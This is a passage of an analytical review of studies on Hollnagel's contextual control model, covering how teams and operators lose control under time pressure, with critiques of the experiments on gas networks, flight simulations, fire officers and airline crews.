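### A published model of the same kind

*Disaster Dynamics* (Rudolph and Repenning, 2002) presents a mathematical model of how a series of small, familiar problems can end in disaster. In the model, pressure first helps people and then overwhelms them. The paper starts from the organisation theorist Karl Weick's analysis of the 1977 collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife, which killed 583 people. The KLM crew faced a diversion, a limit on their duty time, drifting cloud, a narrow runway and garbled radio messages, none of which was extraordinary. The captain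 then began his take-off without clearance, while cloud hid the Pan Am aircraft ahead of him.

The model tracks the number of pending interruptions, which are unexpected outside events that stop people from completing what they were doing. Rudolph and Repenning include only interruptions that people know how to handle, and they measure each one by the number of mental steps it takes to resolve. Each new interruption joins the pile and stays there until someone handles it correctly.

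Rudolph and Repenning define stress as the rate at which people would have to work to clear the pile in the time they want, divided by their normal rate:

stress = (interruptions pending / desired resolution time) / normal resolution rate

The normal rate in the model is 10 interruptions a minute. If 20 are pending and a crew wants to clear them within a minute, it has to work at twice its normal rate, so stress is 2. Stress is therefore the time needed at the normal rate (here, two minutes) divided by the time allowed (one minute). It exceeds 1 when the time needed exceeds the time available, as in Hollnagel's inequality.

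Rudolph and Repenning then model the rate at which people correctly resolve interruptions as an inverted U-shaped function of stress, a relationship psychologists call the Yerkes-Dodson law. As stress rises from a low level, people resolve more interruptions per minute, which shrinks the pile of unresolved interruptions. Past the peak of the curve, more stress makes them resolve fewer, so the pile grows and adds to the stress.

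In their simplest simulations, Rudolph and Repenning began with a system in balance and raised the arrival rate of interruptions for one minute. When they raised it by 100%, the backlog grew, the system worked faster and then it returned to normal. When they raised it by 120%, only a tenth more interruptions arrived in that minute than in the first run, but the system collapsed. It again worked faster at first, but soon fell behind the normal flow of interruptions.

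The inverted U explains why such similar runs ended so differently. The system has two points at which it resolves interruptions as fast as they arrive. After a small disturbance, it returns to the one on the rising side of the curve. The one on the falling side is a tipping point, like the 10 minutes of slack in the invented example. As the usual workload approaches the most that people can handle, the two points move closer together and a smaller disturbance is enough to cause a collapse.

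Rudolph and Repenning suggest that the crew of the American warship *USS Vincennes* may have been in this position in 1988, when it shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The crew was already fighting gunboats, the ship's forward gun had jammed, and they had about seven minutes to decide how to respond to an approaching aircraft. This reading is plausible, but nobody measured how close the crew was to a tipping point.

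In other simulations, the arrival rate varied around an average of 10 interruptions a minute. The system coped with a standard deviation of 1, but with a standard deviation of 2 it ran for more than fifty minutes before crossing the tipping point, then collapsed within a few minutes. The model doesn't include fatigue, so a late collapse need not mean that anyone was tired, since a cluster of interruptions can take a long time to occur. In a larger set of runs with the smallest variation tested, systems survived from 78 to 15,000 minutes.

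The simulations show that this kind of feedback is enough to produce a sudden collapse, but not that real crews behave this way. The accidents can't serve as an independent test because Rudolph and Repenning used such cases to build the model. Critics also question the Yerkes-Dodson law, which comes from a 1908 experiment with mice and electric shocks. Rudolph and Repenning reply that the evidence for it is better in tasks that people must finish within minutes or a few hours. They add that a tipping point requires only that unresolved problems pile up and eventually make performance worse. The exact point of collapse, between 100% and 120%, depends on the curve they chose.

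### Where the model differs from Hollnagel's account

In Hollnagel's loop, a person's own failure can start the decline in control. In Rudolph and Repenning's model, interruptions come from outside, and a mistake doesn't add to the number waiting to be handled. A crew that mishandles an interruption has to try again but doesn't have to repair any damage. The model therefore leaves out part of the effect a failure has in Hollnagel's account. Taylor, Ford and Johnson (2005), in *Why Good Projects Go Bad*, apply the idea of a tipping point to single development projects, in which rework can overwhelm progress. Rework resembles Hollnagel's failed action more closely than an outside interruption does, because the project itself produces it.

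Rudolph and Repenning also differ from Hollnagel in keeping the desired resolution time fixed, so in their model stress rises only because unresolved problems accumulate. In Hollnagel's account, each attempt leaves the operator less time before her deadline, so she could run out even if no new problem arrived.

Rudolph and Repenning's model represents performance as a single number, the rate of correct handling, and doesn't include how people choose their actions. A crew that follows a procedure and a crew that reacts to the loudest alarm look the same in the model if they resolve interruptions equally fast. The model also leaves out unfamiliar problems, which Hollnagel considers a main cause of scrambled control.

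Unlike Hollnagel's table of modes, the model predicts that the pile and people's output will both grow before a collapse, and only then will output fall. Rudolph and Repenning suggest that managers could use this pattern as an early warning if later studies confirm it. A supervisor who looks only at output might mistake the approaching collapse for a good day. The crew could make the same mistake, because working a little harder has always been enough until the tipping point.

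The two accounts also disagree about recovery. In Hollnagel's loop, one correct action can start to restore control, even in the scrambled mode. In Rudolph and Repenning's simulations, people past the tipping point still resolve some interruptions correctly, but new ones arrive faster than they can resolve them. To recover, people need fewer interruptions or more capacity to handle them.

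## Do teams move between the modes in the order the model predicts?

If a team's spare time shrinks a few minutes at a time, Hollnagel's model predicts that the team will lose control in steps, from strategic to tactical, then to opportunistic and finally to scrambled, and regain it through the same steps in reverse. Stanton and colleagues tested this prediction with teams running a simulated gas network and found that 275 of the 280 mode changes were between neighbouring modes. They took this as support for the model, but much of the pattern would probably appear whatever made the teams change mode.

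### The gas-network experiment

Stanton and colleagues recruited 96 people, who formed 24 teams of four. Most were students, and just under half had some engineering experience. After an hour of training, each team ran the network for about an hour.

The experiment had four conditions, with six teams in each. Half the teams worked together in one place, and the other half worked in separate locations connected by telephone and video. Within each arrangement, half the teams had a "virtual" display, a three-dimensional picture of the valve, pipes, gas holder and customers. The other half had an "abstract" display, in which six quantities, such as the pressure at the end of the day, formed the corners of a hexagon. A regular green hexagon showed the best possible result and a red one showed the predicted result, so a lopsided red hexagon meant that a problem was predicted.

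One researcher then went through the recordings and assigned each minute to one of the four modes. The moves between modes, added up over all the teams, were:

| From | To strategic | To tactical | To opportunistic | To scrambled | All moves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | – | 17 | 2 | 0 | 19 |
| Tactical | 5 | – | 87 | 3 | 95 |
| Opportunistic | 0 | 77 | – | 44 | 121 |
| Scrambled | 0 | 0 | 45 | – | 45 |
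| All moves in | 5 | 94 | 134 | 47 | 280 |

The average team changed mode about 12 times, or once every five minutes. More than half of the moves, 164, were between tactical and opportunistic control. From opportunistic control, teams moved up to tactical 77 times and down to scrambled 44 times. Teams that left scrambled control always went to opportunistic control.

Stanton and colleagues count all five skipped steps against the model. But their introduction allows that a team might move directly between tactical and scrambled control, which would leave only two exceptions. Allowing that move makes the model look slightly better, but it also weakens the test slightly because fewer jumps could count against the model.

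### Are moves between neighbouring modes informative?

Of the 280 recorded moves, 98% were between neighbouring modes, which is clearly more than random choice would produce. If each team leaving a mode had picked one of the other three with equal probability, about 165 moves (59%) would have been between neighbours, mainly because tactical and opportunistic control each have a neighbour on both sides. If teams had picked modes in proportion to how often teams entered them in the experiment, the figure would have been about 220 (79%).

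A more serious alternative is that the researcher was tracking something that changes slowly. If someone records the outdoor temperature every minute and sorts it into cold, cool, warm and hot, nearly every change will be between neighbouring bands. The record would confirm that the bands are in the right order, but it wouldn't explain what warms or cools the air. A team's workload, alertness or mood would produce the same pattern if it changed slowly enough. The recorded mode changed from one minute to the next only about a fifth of the time, so whatever the researcher was tracking changed fairly slowly.

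The table supports the order of the modes. Teams moved directly between tactical and scrambled control only three times, and they should have done so often if opportunistic control did not belong between the two. This fits Hollnagel's view of the modes as regions on one continuum. Stanton and colleagues did not test whether failed actions came before the downward moves, so the table doesn't show what moves a team along the continuum.

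Stanton and colleagues found no moves between strategic and scrambled control. They suggest that participants may never have faced a change rapid enough to make them skip the modes in between. Demand for gas in the simulation changed without warning, but there were no explosions. Stanton and colleagues add that the "vagaries of the categorisation scheme" could also be responsible.

### How coding errors could produce neighbouring moves

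A second researcher coded three of the 24 tapes, chosen at random, and the two coders' results had a rank correlation of 0.793. Stanton and colleagues consider this enough for a high degree of confidence. But a rank correlation measures whether two coders put the minutes in a similar order, which they can do without choosing the same modes. If one coder labels three minutes strategic, tactical and opportunistic, and the other labels them tactical, opportunistic and scrambled, their rank correlation is perfect even though they disagree about every minute. The share of minutes on which the coders agreed would be more useful, but the paper doesn't include it.

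Coding errors affect the count of moves more than the time in each mode. Suppose a team spends ten minutes in tactical control and the coder mistakes the fifth minute for opportunistic control. The time in tactical control is wrong by only one minute, but the table gains two false moves between neighbouring modes. Coders are most likely to confuse neighbouring modes, so their errors probably add far more to the 275 moves between neighbours than to the 5 other moves.

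The coder may also have known which order the model predicts. If a minute started with planning and ended in panic, the coder could reasonably have labelled it opportunistic as a compromise, which would turn a jump into two small steps. One-minute intervals can also have the opposite effect, since a team that passes through opportunistic control in twenty seconds may appear to skip it. Researchers could test for the coder's influence by cutting the recordings into one-minute clips, shuffling them and giving them to coders who don't know the prediction.

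### Did teams lose control over the hour?

Stanton and colleagues cite how often teams moved back up to higher modes of control as evidence against a gradual deterioration. The teams did recover, but that doesn't show that they ended the sessions in the same modes in which they began.

Teams left strategic control 19 times and entered it only 5 times. Within one session, a team can leave a mode at most one more time than it enters that mode, and only if it starts there and ends in another. So if the table contains every move, at least 14 of the 24 teams began in strategic control and ended in another mode. Teams entered opportunistic control 134 times and left it 121 times, so 13 more sessions ended in that mode than began in it.

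This doesn't necessarily mean that the teams were getting worse at the task, since it makes sense to plan at the start and there is less left to plan for near the end. The table also doesn't show when the change happened. Teams might have dropped out of strategic control in the first ten minutes and then fluctuated around the same level for the rest of the hour.

Silence could also explain part of the imbalance. The researchers' chart of time spent in each mode has a fifth category, "no interaction", which the transition table omits. If a team started to plan after a silence, the table would not count its entry into strategic control but would count its later exit. In *Virtuality in Human Supervisory Control*, Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues report further results from what appear to be the same 24 teams. Six of the 12 separated teams had periods without interaction, and none of the teams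 that worked together did. To explain the whole imbalance, those six teams would need to have started planning after a silence at least twice each on average. That is possible, but it seems more likely that many teams began by planning.

Teams entered scrambled control 47 times and left it 45 times. At this workload, they evidently didn't get stuck in it the way the system in Rudolph and Repenning's simulations does beyond the tipping point. The table doesn't show how long each spell lasted, though, so some teams may have taken much longer than others to recover.

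Moves down also made up a smaller share of moves out of opportunistic control (44 of 121) than out of tactical control (90 of 95). This doesn't rule out that a lower mode makes a further fall more likely, because the shares ignore how long teams spent in each mode. A team that drops after twenty minutes in tactical control counts the same as one that drops after one minute. A better comparison would use the number of moves down per minute spent in each mode.

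### Teams together and teams apart

Teams that worked together showed more orderly control than separated teams. Whichever display they used, they spent more time in tactical control than separated teams with the abstract display, and less time in scrambled control than separated teams with the virtual display. Among the separated teams, those with the abstract display spent more time in opportunistic control than those with the virtual display.

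Some of these differences were very consistent. Stanton and colleagues compared how long virtual-display teams working together and abstract-display teams working apart spent in tactical control. Each condition had six teams, so there were 36 possible pairs with one team from each. The test statistic was 0.5, which means that the team working together had more tactical time in 35 pairs and tied in the other.

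Four modes and six pairs of conditions allow 24 comparisons, and at the usual 5% significance level about one would be significant by chance. Stanton and colleagues corrected for this but don't say how many comparisons the correction covered. Correcting for all 24 would require a significance level of about 0.2%, but they report levels only as below 1% or below 0.5%.

The recordings suggest why separation mattered. Some separated teams said nothing for several minutes at the start, and their members tended to make decisions alone. The abstract display showed only a prediction for the end of the day, so teams needed to plan more, but separated teams often used the spare time to work independently. If the hexagon became badly distorted after a few steps of the simulation, they had to react. In teams that worked together, someone usually coordinated, others did the calculations, and members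 quickly helped anyone who was confused.

According to Stanton and colleagues, the teams that worked in the same place also ran the network at closer to the lowest possible cost, so teams performed better in the more orderly conditions. But being in the same place could have improved both planning and costs without one causing the other. They don't report whether, within a condition, the teams that spent more time in tactical control had lower costs. The choice of display had no significant effect on cost, even though it affected how separated teams divided their time between modes.

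### A later test with individuals

Nearly two decades later, Rauffet, Said and colleagues, in *Cognitive Control Modes and Mental Workload*, found a less orderly pattern. Twenty male students managed the fuel tanks of a simulated aircraft, trying to keep two of the tanks near 2,500 units. Each student did three runs, two of them with a second task. The first three minutes of each run were easier, and a long pump failure made the next four harder. The researchers assigned one control mode to each part of a run, based on the fuel levels.

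The student's mode changed between the easier and the harder part in 30 of the 56 runs in the transition table. In 21 of those, the new mode was a neighbour of the old one, and in 9 the student skipped at least one mode. Random choice would have produced about 19 neighbouring moves, so 21 is barely better than chance. None of the four runs that left strategic control went to tactical. One went to opportunistic and three to scrambled. Rauffet and colleagues nevertheless suggest that people move linearly between the modes, and describe their result as consistent with the gas-network experiment.

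Their results are only weak evidence for that conclusion, because a student could have passed through several modes in three or four minutes and the table would show only a jump. The coding may also have produced some jumps. To count as strategic, a student had to keep a generous reserve in at least one tank, with a peak between 2,750 and 3,000 units, but a level well above 3,050 counted as scrambled. A student who overfilled a tank could therefore go from the highest mode to the lowest. The pump failures emptied the tanks faster, so this may not have happened often.

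Feigh and colleagues also introduced a sudden disruption in their airline experiment. Two minutes into an eight-minute run, they told the students that an aircraft had to divert because of a bomb threat. Ten of the 16 students reported a change of mode during that run. However, the students rated only the mode they had used for most of the run, so we can't tell from their answers what order the modes came in or whether any were skipped.

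### Fire officers in five-minute intervals

Lindbom and colleagues developed a more explicit scoring method and tried it on 22 fire officers at a Swedish training college. The officers were experienced at commanding firefighters at the scene but new to staff work. Each of two groups of eleven did two exercises as the staff of a remote head office, supporting an officer at the scene by telephone and radio. The first exercise, a plane crash near a lake with 85 passengers, lasted about an hour. The second, an accident involving a truck with hazardous goods, lasted about two hours.

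The researchers assigned a control mode to each five-minute interval. They wanted intervals short enough to catch changes of mode, but long enough for a group to seek information and compare options. An evaluator judged four visible signs from the recordings (information seeking, comparing options, following a procedure and distraction by a strong signal). After the exercise, the group filled in a questionnaire that provided nine more signs, such as its goals, its time and whether it had checked the results of its actions.

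Each sign is worth one point, split equally if it fits more than one mode. The evaluator's points are divided by four and the questionnaire points by nine, so that the longer questionnaire doesn't outweigh the observations. The team is assigned the mode with the highest total.

In minutes 25 to 30 of the plane crash, for example, the first group looked up other organisations' resources only because the officer in charge had asked, which counted as opportunistic. It also sent out units meant to cover the fire station, without discussing any alternatives, and this was opportunistic too. But it used suitable staff tools, which counted as following a procedure and was therefore tactical. The evaluator could not judge the fourth sign. With the questionnaire points added, the scores were:

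| Mode | Evaluator's points | Questionnaire points | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | 0 | 2.8 | 0/4 + 2.8/9 | 0.31 |
| Opportunistic | 2 | 3.8 | 2/4 + 3.8/9 | 0.92 |
| Tactical | 1 | 1.8 | 1/4 + 1.8/9 | 0.45 |
| Strategic | 0 | 0.5 | 0/4 + 0.5/9 | 0.05 |

One interval was clearly opportunistic, but the next was classified as scrambled. The group gave one set of questionnaire answers for each long stretch of the exercise, so those answers hadn't changed. The difference came entirely from the evaluator, who saw the group struggling with its internal flow of information and seeking none from outside, which counted as scrambled. The group was still using its staff tools, and the evaluator could not judge whether it compared alternatives. Scrambled control now scored 0.56, tactical 0.45 and opportunistic 0.42 (Lindbom and colleagues cut the scores off after two decimals).

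If the evaluator had instead marked information seeking as "not observed", scrambled control would have scored 0.31 and tactical control would have had the highest score. Lindbom and colleagues found it difficult to tell the absence of information seeking from a failure to observe it. One doubtful mark can therefore decide whether a group appears to fall from opportunistic to scrambled control or rise from opportunistic to tactical. Both moves are between neighbouring modes, so counting such moves would not reveal the mistake.

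The four sessions went as follows:

| Group | Plane crash | Hazardous goods |
|---|---|---|
| First | Mostly around opportunistic, with three five-minute spells of scrambled control and one of tactical | Tactical, except for two five-minute intervals between tactical and opportunistic |
| Second | Tactical throughout | Tactical, except for one five-minute interval between tactical and strategic |

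Most changes were between neighbouring modes, although Lindbom and colleagues mention one drop straight from tactical to scrambled control. The mode hardly changed in three of the four sessions, so there are too few changes to test the predicted order.

Nearly all the movement between modes came from the first group's plane crash session, the only one in which the officers received the questionnaire in English. They had trouble understanding it, and someone had to translate it on the spot. The language problem can't explain changes between intervals that share the same answers, but it could have affected the session's overall scores. Lindbom and colleagues also didn't check whether a second evaluator would have chosen the same modes.

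The people who played the staff at the scene deliberately kept the groups under stress and gave stressful information more often to a group that was coping well, so the two groups didn't do quite the same exercise. The second group may have stayed in tactical control under greater pressure than the first group faced, or the extra pressure may have lowered its scores.

Lindbom and colleagues say their results support the contextual control model because the groups that lost control moved into opportunistic or scrambled control. But their method identifies a loss of control by a drop to a lower mode, so this result was almost inevitable. Two of the nine questionnaire signs also concern whether the group had enough time, so the score partly measures the supposed cause of losing control.

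The researchers did not compare the modes with outcomes, such as whether a group achieved its goals or how quickly it worked, and they call this an important question for future studies. The instructors thought the second group generally did better and that both groups improved in the second exercise, which fits the scores. By then the groups had practiced and received another hour of teaching, so the improvement may have come as much from learning as from any difference between the two emergencies.

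## Do lost time and failed actions cause the loss of control?

A link between too little time and a low mode of control is evidence for Hollnagel's loop only if the researcher determined the mode without considering time. Suppose a researcher watches recordings of operators at work, assigns each stretch to one of the four modes, and reports that operators in scrambled control nearly always had too little time. If she used lack of time as a sign of scrambled control, she was bound to find this. Much of the evidence for the loop is open to this objection.

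The objection applies to Woltjer and colleagues' study of airline crews, because its raters counted available time among the signs of a crew's control mode. It also applies, to a lesser extent, to the study of fire officers, because their questionnaire asked about time.

A similar problem affects Hollnagel's claim that a lower mode makes failure more likely. A researcher who identifies the mode by how badly someone performs can't then use it to explain the bad performance. In the fuel-tank experiment, for example, the fuel levels determined the mode, so students in scrambled control were by definition bad at managing fuel.

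### Could the model simply be a description?

A defender of the model can reply that it was never meant to uncover hidden mental causes. Woltjer and colleagues present it as a functional account, which uses observable performance to characterise what people and equipment do together, and contrast it with models that rely on mental constructs such as workload. Stanton and colleagues similarly report Hollnagel's view that researchers should analyse team behaviour at a macro level rather than a micro level. On this reading, the mode is a label for how orderly the work is, and having enough time is part of that order. Using time to identify the mode is then no more circular than using a temperature of 39 °C to identify a fever.

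Calling a high temperature a fever describes it, but saying that the fever caused the temperature would be circular. Hollnagel did make causal claims about control. In a 1993 passage quoted by Feigh and colleagues, he wrote that "a combination of situational and person (or internal) conditions" determines when people change modes. In the degradation loop, each step is supposed to cause the next. Woltjer and colleagues also go beyond description, concluding that the modes help explain how well crews performed.

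The defence therefore works for the four modes as a vocabulary, but not for the loop. To test the loop, researchers need to identify the modes without using time. They could use the definitions that Feigh and colleagues quote from the 1993 book, because these concern how far ahead a person looks and what she bases her choice on. The 2005 table, which Woltjer and colleagues used, is unsuitable because it includes a column for time.

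### Experiments that set the time limit

Feigh and colleagues avoided most of the circularity in their airline rescheduling experiment. They set the time limits themselves, and the students read the 1993 definitions before rating their own control. The students generally rated their control as more strategic when they had more time. The 3-minute ratings differed reliably from the 13- and 18-minute ratings, but the 8-minute ratings didn't differ reliably from any of the others.

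The students couldn't choose their time limits, and the researchers balanced the order of the runs, so the shortage of time probably caused the lower ratings. This is the most direct evidence that time affects the control mode, but it relies on the students' own ratings of their control. A student who has just run out of time may call her control scrambled because the run went badly. The ratings of mode were in fact related to how frustrated the students felt and how well they thought they had done, but not to how demanding they found the task or how much effort they made.

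One measure, how much optional information students used, didn't depend on self-rating. This information was helpful but unnecessary, and it was available only outside the computer, so each request took time. Students with longer time limits used more of it, with a correlation of 0.65. Hollnagel would expect this if people cut back on evaluation when time is short, though a student with 3 minutes also had fewer opportunities to ask.

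The same experiment gave weaker support for the second half of the loop, since the time limit only marginally affected the quality of the solutions.

The bomb-threat run also fits the model only partly. After hearing about the threat, students felt more time pressure, mental demand and frustration, but their ratings of control didn't change significantly. However, the disruption did help to predict the control mode in a regression that also included the time limit and the use of outside information. Neither analysis is conclusive, because the study had only 16 students.

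*Strategy Selection in Teams* describes another experiment that varied time pressure, in which pairs of people searched for and retrieved objects in a simulated environment. Individuals and teams maintained their performance by adapting their control modes. This suggests that a change of mode under time pressure doesn't have to lead to more failures. The loop would then stop there, at least until the pressure became too great for the cruder way of working.

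Kim and colleagues set the difficulty of their air traffic game, so their results also give some causal evidence that harder tasks lower the control mode. The evidence that difficulty does this by changing participants' perceived resources is weaker, because they didn't vary perceived resources independently of difficulty. They write that empirical validation of the model's mechanisms "remains limited".

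### Nine airline crews with separate expert scores

The Boeing 747 experiment provides another way to avoid the circularity. Two raters assigned the control modes, and three industry experts scored each crew on whether it had carried out seven desirable actions for handling the engines after the bird strike and eight for the second approach. The experts weren't rating time or control mode, so their scores didn't have to match the modes.

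Woltjer and colleagues report these modes and scores for nine of the crews:

| Crew | Mode, engines | Score, engines | Mode, second approach | Score, second approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Tactical to strategic | 71% | Strategic to tactical | 75% |
| 10 | Strategic, partly tactical | 57% | Strategic, then tactical | 75% |
| 11 | Opportunistic | 29% | Tactical, then strategic | 75% |
| 1 | Tactical | 57% | Tactical | 63% |
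| 2 | Opportunistic, partly tactical | 29% | Opportunistic, partly tactical | 63% |
| 8 | Opportunistic | 57% | Tactical, partly opportunistic | 50% |
| 5 | Scrambled to opportunistic | 29% | Tactical, partly opportunistic | 38% |
| 12 | Opportunistic, then scrambled | 14% | Scrambled, partly opportunistic | 13% |
| 4 | Opportunistic, then scrambled | 43% | Opportunistic, partly scrambled | 0% |

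On the second approach, the three crews between tactical and strategic control all scored 75%, while the mostly scrambled crew scored 13% and the mostly opportunistic crew 4 scored 0%. Woltjer and colleagues conclude that higher control modes correspond to higher scores. They ran no statistical tests, because neither the steps between modes nor the items on the experts' list are equal. A rank correlation uses only the order of the crews. Calculated from the table, it is about 0.75 for the engines and 0.9 for the second approach.

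These correlations are probably too high. The researchers had data from twelve crews and chose nine, five with scores towards the low end of the range and four towards the high end. Leaving out the crews in the middle makes an association look stronger. The researchers describe the two assessments as independent, but anyone who knew why a crew had been picked had a clue to its score.

A bigger problem is that the experts and the raters partly judged the same behaviour. Six of the eight items for the second approach concern gathering information, evaluating or planning. Crews earned credit for reviewing the state of the aircraft, asking air traffic control about the weather and the runway, assessing the runway, checking that the aircraft was controllable, discussing its energy and giving a briefing. The raters assigned the modes partly by how thoroughly each crew evaluated its situation, so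 a crew that talked through the state of its aircraft would do well on both measures.

The engine list consists mostly of things to do, such as pulling back the thrust levers on the affected engines and running two checklists. The link between mode and score was weaker there than on the approach, which would be expected if overlapping criteria account for part of the link on the approach. But with only nine crews, the difference between 0.75 and 0.9 could easily be chance.

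The two halves of the table also don't give 18 independent observations, because the second approach took place largely while the crew was still dealing with the engines. Crew 5 was mostly scrambled in one activity and mostly tactical in the other, even though the time available for each was much the same. The researchers note that the crew gave priority to flying the aircraft. Available time alone can't explain this difference, and a crew's mode may also depend on which goal it is pursuing.

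### Did the crews run out of time or use it badly?

Every 747 crew met the same failures and was free to land soon or to stabilise the aircraft and diagnose the engines first. The researchers didn't vary the crews' time, so the differences in time came largely from the crews' own decisions. When handling the engines, crews 1, 6 and 10 created enough time for themselves and carried out four, five and four of the seven actions respectively. The other six crews averaged just over two.

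This could mean that having time kept the three crews in control, or equally that crews already in control knew to make time before doing anything else. Hollnagel's loop allows influence in both directions, so we can't tell from the association whether lack of time lowered any crew's control mode.

The order of events within a crew is more informative. Crew 12 ran short of time because it turned early, but its evaluation was already rudimentary while it still had time, and it did hardly any evaluation afterwards. Its poor control seems to have come before the shortage, and may have caused it. Crew 4 fits Hollnagel's order better. It had just enough time until it made a short turn, after which its evaluation went from concrete to rudimentary and its control from opportunistic to scrambled. Both crews lost time through their own choices, which isn't quite the same as an action failing.

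In the Airbus experiment, planning ahead even seems to have saved time. Woltjer and colleagues compared the crews that landed in Brussels, away from the storm, with those that landed in Amsterdam. In the first five minutes after deciding to cancel the flight, planning made up 76% of the Brussels crews' activities and 52% of the Amsterdam crews'. Between then and the last five minutes before they settled on an airport, the Brussels crews needed only 23 planning activities, compared with 90 for the Amsterdam crews.

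In the model, people who are short of time cut back on evaluation because it takes time. The results from these crews suggest that cutting it early can leave people worse off. However, the measures in this comparison also overlap, because one of the six items in the experts' anticipation score credited crews for not landing in Amsterdam.

### Adding tasks until control breaks down

An experimenter can also put people under pressure by giving them more to do in the same time. Rauffet, Moga and Kostenko (2024), in *Cognitive control and mental workload in multitasking*, did this with 17 people aged 21 to 45 in a simplified flight simulation. The main task was to keep a position on target with a joystick. In different ten-minute conditions, they also had to respond to system alarms, handle radio messages and manage fuel.

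The researchers divided the recordings into 30-second windows and determined the control mode in each from the tracking task alone. In tactical control, a participant made small corrections and never left the target. In opportunistic control, she made several medium-sized movements or strayed from the target for no more than five seconds. In scrambled control, she was far from the target for more than five seconds and made large joystick movements. The researchers observed no strategic control and describe criteria only for the other three modes.

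The table shows the share of windows in each mode. Rauffet and colleagues give most of these figures, and the rest follow by subtraction.

| Tasks | Tactical | Opportunistic | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking and alarms | 54% | 36% | 10% |
| Tracking and radio | 35% | 48% | 17% |
| Tracking, alarms and radio | 26% | 49% | 25% |
| All four | 10% | 41% | 49% |

(In their discussion, they put scrambled control at under 10% for tracking and radio, which doesn't match the 17% in their results.)

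The differences between conditions were highly significant, although the test treated every window as a separate observation and each person supplied up to 80 of them. The effect is large enough that it would probably remain significant under a stricter test. The type of task mattered as well as the number, since people tracked less well with the radio as the second task than with the alarms.

Extra tasks made people worse at tracking, but it is much less clear whether they also changed how people chose their actions. A participant might see that a fuel tank will soon run low and leave the joystick for eight seconds to open a valve. When she came back, she would be far from the target and need a large movement to return to it. The coding would probably count that window as scrambled, even though she had planned ahead and set priorities, which is typical of strategic control.

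The measurements of effort could have helped here because they don't depend on the joystick. Rauffet and colleagues recorded eye movements, pupil size and heart rate, and analysed data from 14 of the participants. They found that pupils were narrower and fixations longer under tactical control than under scrambled control, and they interpreted this as less effort and more focused attention.

The published estimates imply that the difference in pupil size disappeared when people had all four tasks, and the difference in fixations disappeared with three tasks or four. So in the hardest condition, where scrambled control was most common, neither measure separated scrambled from tactical control in the expected way. Heart rate variability usually falls when people work harder mentally, so it is also puzzling that it was lowest with tracking and alarms, the condition with the most tactical control.

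### A reserve that protects against a broken pump

The long pump breakdown in the fuel-tank experiment offers a different kind of evidence. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, reports how many runs were in each mode before and during it:

| Mode | Before the long breakdown | During it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 23 | 28 |
| Tactical | 26 | 3 |
| Opportunistic | 3 | 10 |
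| Scrambled | 4 | 15 |

The students in strategic control stayed there in 19 of 23 runs. Of the 26 runs that began in tactical control, only 3 stayed there, while 14 dropped to a lower mode and 9 rose to strategic control.

The reserve of fuel that counted as strategic control acts much like slack, because it gives a student more time to respond before a tank runs low. The result therefore fits the idea that a failure does most harm to people with little to spare. It also shows that the same breakdown can reduce some people's control and prompt others to build up a reserve.

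But the fuel level determined the student's mode, and the reserve would delay the fuel running low whatever she was thinking, because a full tank takes longer to run low than a half-full one.

Adding a second task didn't lower the mode in this experiment. Most students kept the mode they had used when managing fuel alone or moved to a higher one. Rauffet attributes this to learning, since the fuel-only run always came first. He also suggests that students may have prioritized the fuel task over the other one. In the later multitasking experiment, the researchers again coded only the task they had presented as most important, but performance fell sharply as they added tasks. Extra load evidently doesn't lower the measured mode in every task, and practice from earlier runs can hide its effect.

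### What happens after a person's own action fails?

None of the experiments above randomly made some people's actions fail and then compared their control modes with those of people whose actions had worked. The pump breakdown and the bomb threat were both external events. Imposing time limits and extra tasks can show what happens once time is short, but not whether a failed action starts the loss of control.

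The 747 scenario came close to testing this by accident. During the climb away from the abandoned landing, the autopilot stopped following the heading the crew had commanded. Three crews had already switched the autopilot off, so they didn't experience the fault in the same way. One of them, crew 6, later turned it on to reduce the crew's workload and checked that it was working. Crews 10 and 12 experienced the fault, switched the autopilot off and didn't consider using it again. Woltjer and colleagues think this was probably because of the earlier failure.

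A crew can thus lose a useful tool as well as time when something fails. A crew that no longer trusts its autopilot has to fly by hand while it deals with the engines, which leaves it less attention for everything else long after it has handled the original fault. This alone doesn't determine how well a crew does, though, since crew 10 finished among the best and crew 12 among the worst.

In the Airbus experiment, another crew failed twice at its main goal of landing in Amsterdam, then chose a better one and diverted to Brussels. Hollnagel's loop allows for such a recovery if the crew has enough time left, but the researchers classified this crew's activities without assigning the crew a control mode.

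### Why failures cluster even without a loop

Existing records probably do show that failures tend to follow failures, but there is a mundane explanation for this, so checking the records can't replace special experiments.

Imagine a control room in which half the operators fail at 10% of their actions and the other half at 40%. Each operator's failure rate is constant, so nobody gets worse after a failure. Across all operators, 25% of actions fail. An operator who has just failed is more likely to be one of the weaker ones, however, and the chance that her next action also fails is

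(0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.4²) / 0.25 = 34%

After a success, the corresponding chance is

(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.75 = 22%

An analyst who pooled the records would find that the risk of failure is higher by more than half after an earlier failure. This increase only reflects differences in skill, but she could easily mistake it for Hollnagel's loop.

Comparing each operator with herself removes this problem, but difficult periods still produce several failures close together and tend to leave less time. An operator who fails twice during a storm may have failed the second time because of the storm rather than the first failure. It therefore matters whether an experimenter causes the first failure.

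### What reaction-time experiments can add

Psychologists have long studied the effects of errors in much simpler tasks. Over hundreds of trials, a participant presses one of two keys depending on what appears on a screen, and researchers compare her responses after errors with those after correct answers. People typically respond more slowly just after an error, which psychologists call post-error slowing.

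The slowing has at least two possible explanations. The participant may be more careful, which should make her next answer more accurate. Or the error may distract her, which should make it less accurate, particularly if the next trial arrives before she has recovered. Laboratory experiments have found both effects, and the length of the pause before the next trial seems to matter.

If distraction is the right explanation, it resembles a small part of Hollnagel's account, since a person with little time after a failure would do worse than one who can pause. But a reaction-time task lacks most of what drives his loop. A wrong key press leaves nothing to repair and doesn't bring a deadline closer, and the next trial is a new problem, whereas an operator whose pump has failed still has to deal with the falling level in the tank.

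The time scales also differ greatly. A disturbance that lasts a second or two can ruin the next answer in a laboratory task, but an operator with ten minutes left can wait for it to pass. It would matter more to a pilot whose engine surges seconds after another warning. The effect also differs in direction. In Hollnagel's account a person hurries after a failure because she has less time, whereas in the laboratory she usually slows down. If she had a fixed amount of time for all the trials, slowing down after each error would use some of it up, and she might eventually have to hurry. A task with this limit would be a much better model of the loop.

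### An experiment that could separate failure from lost time

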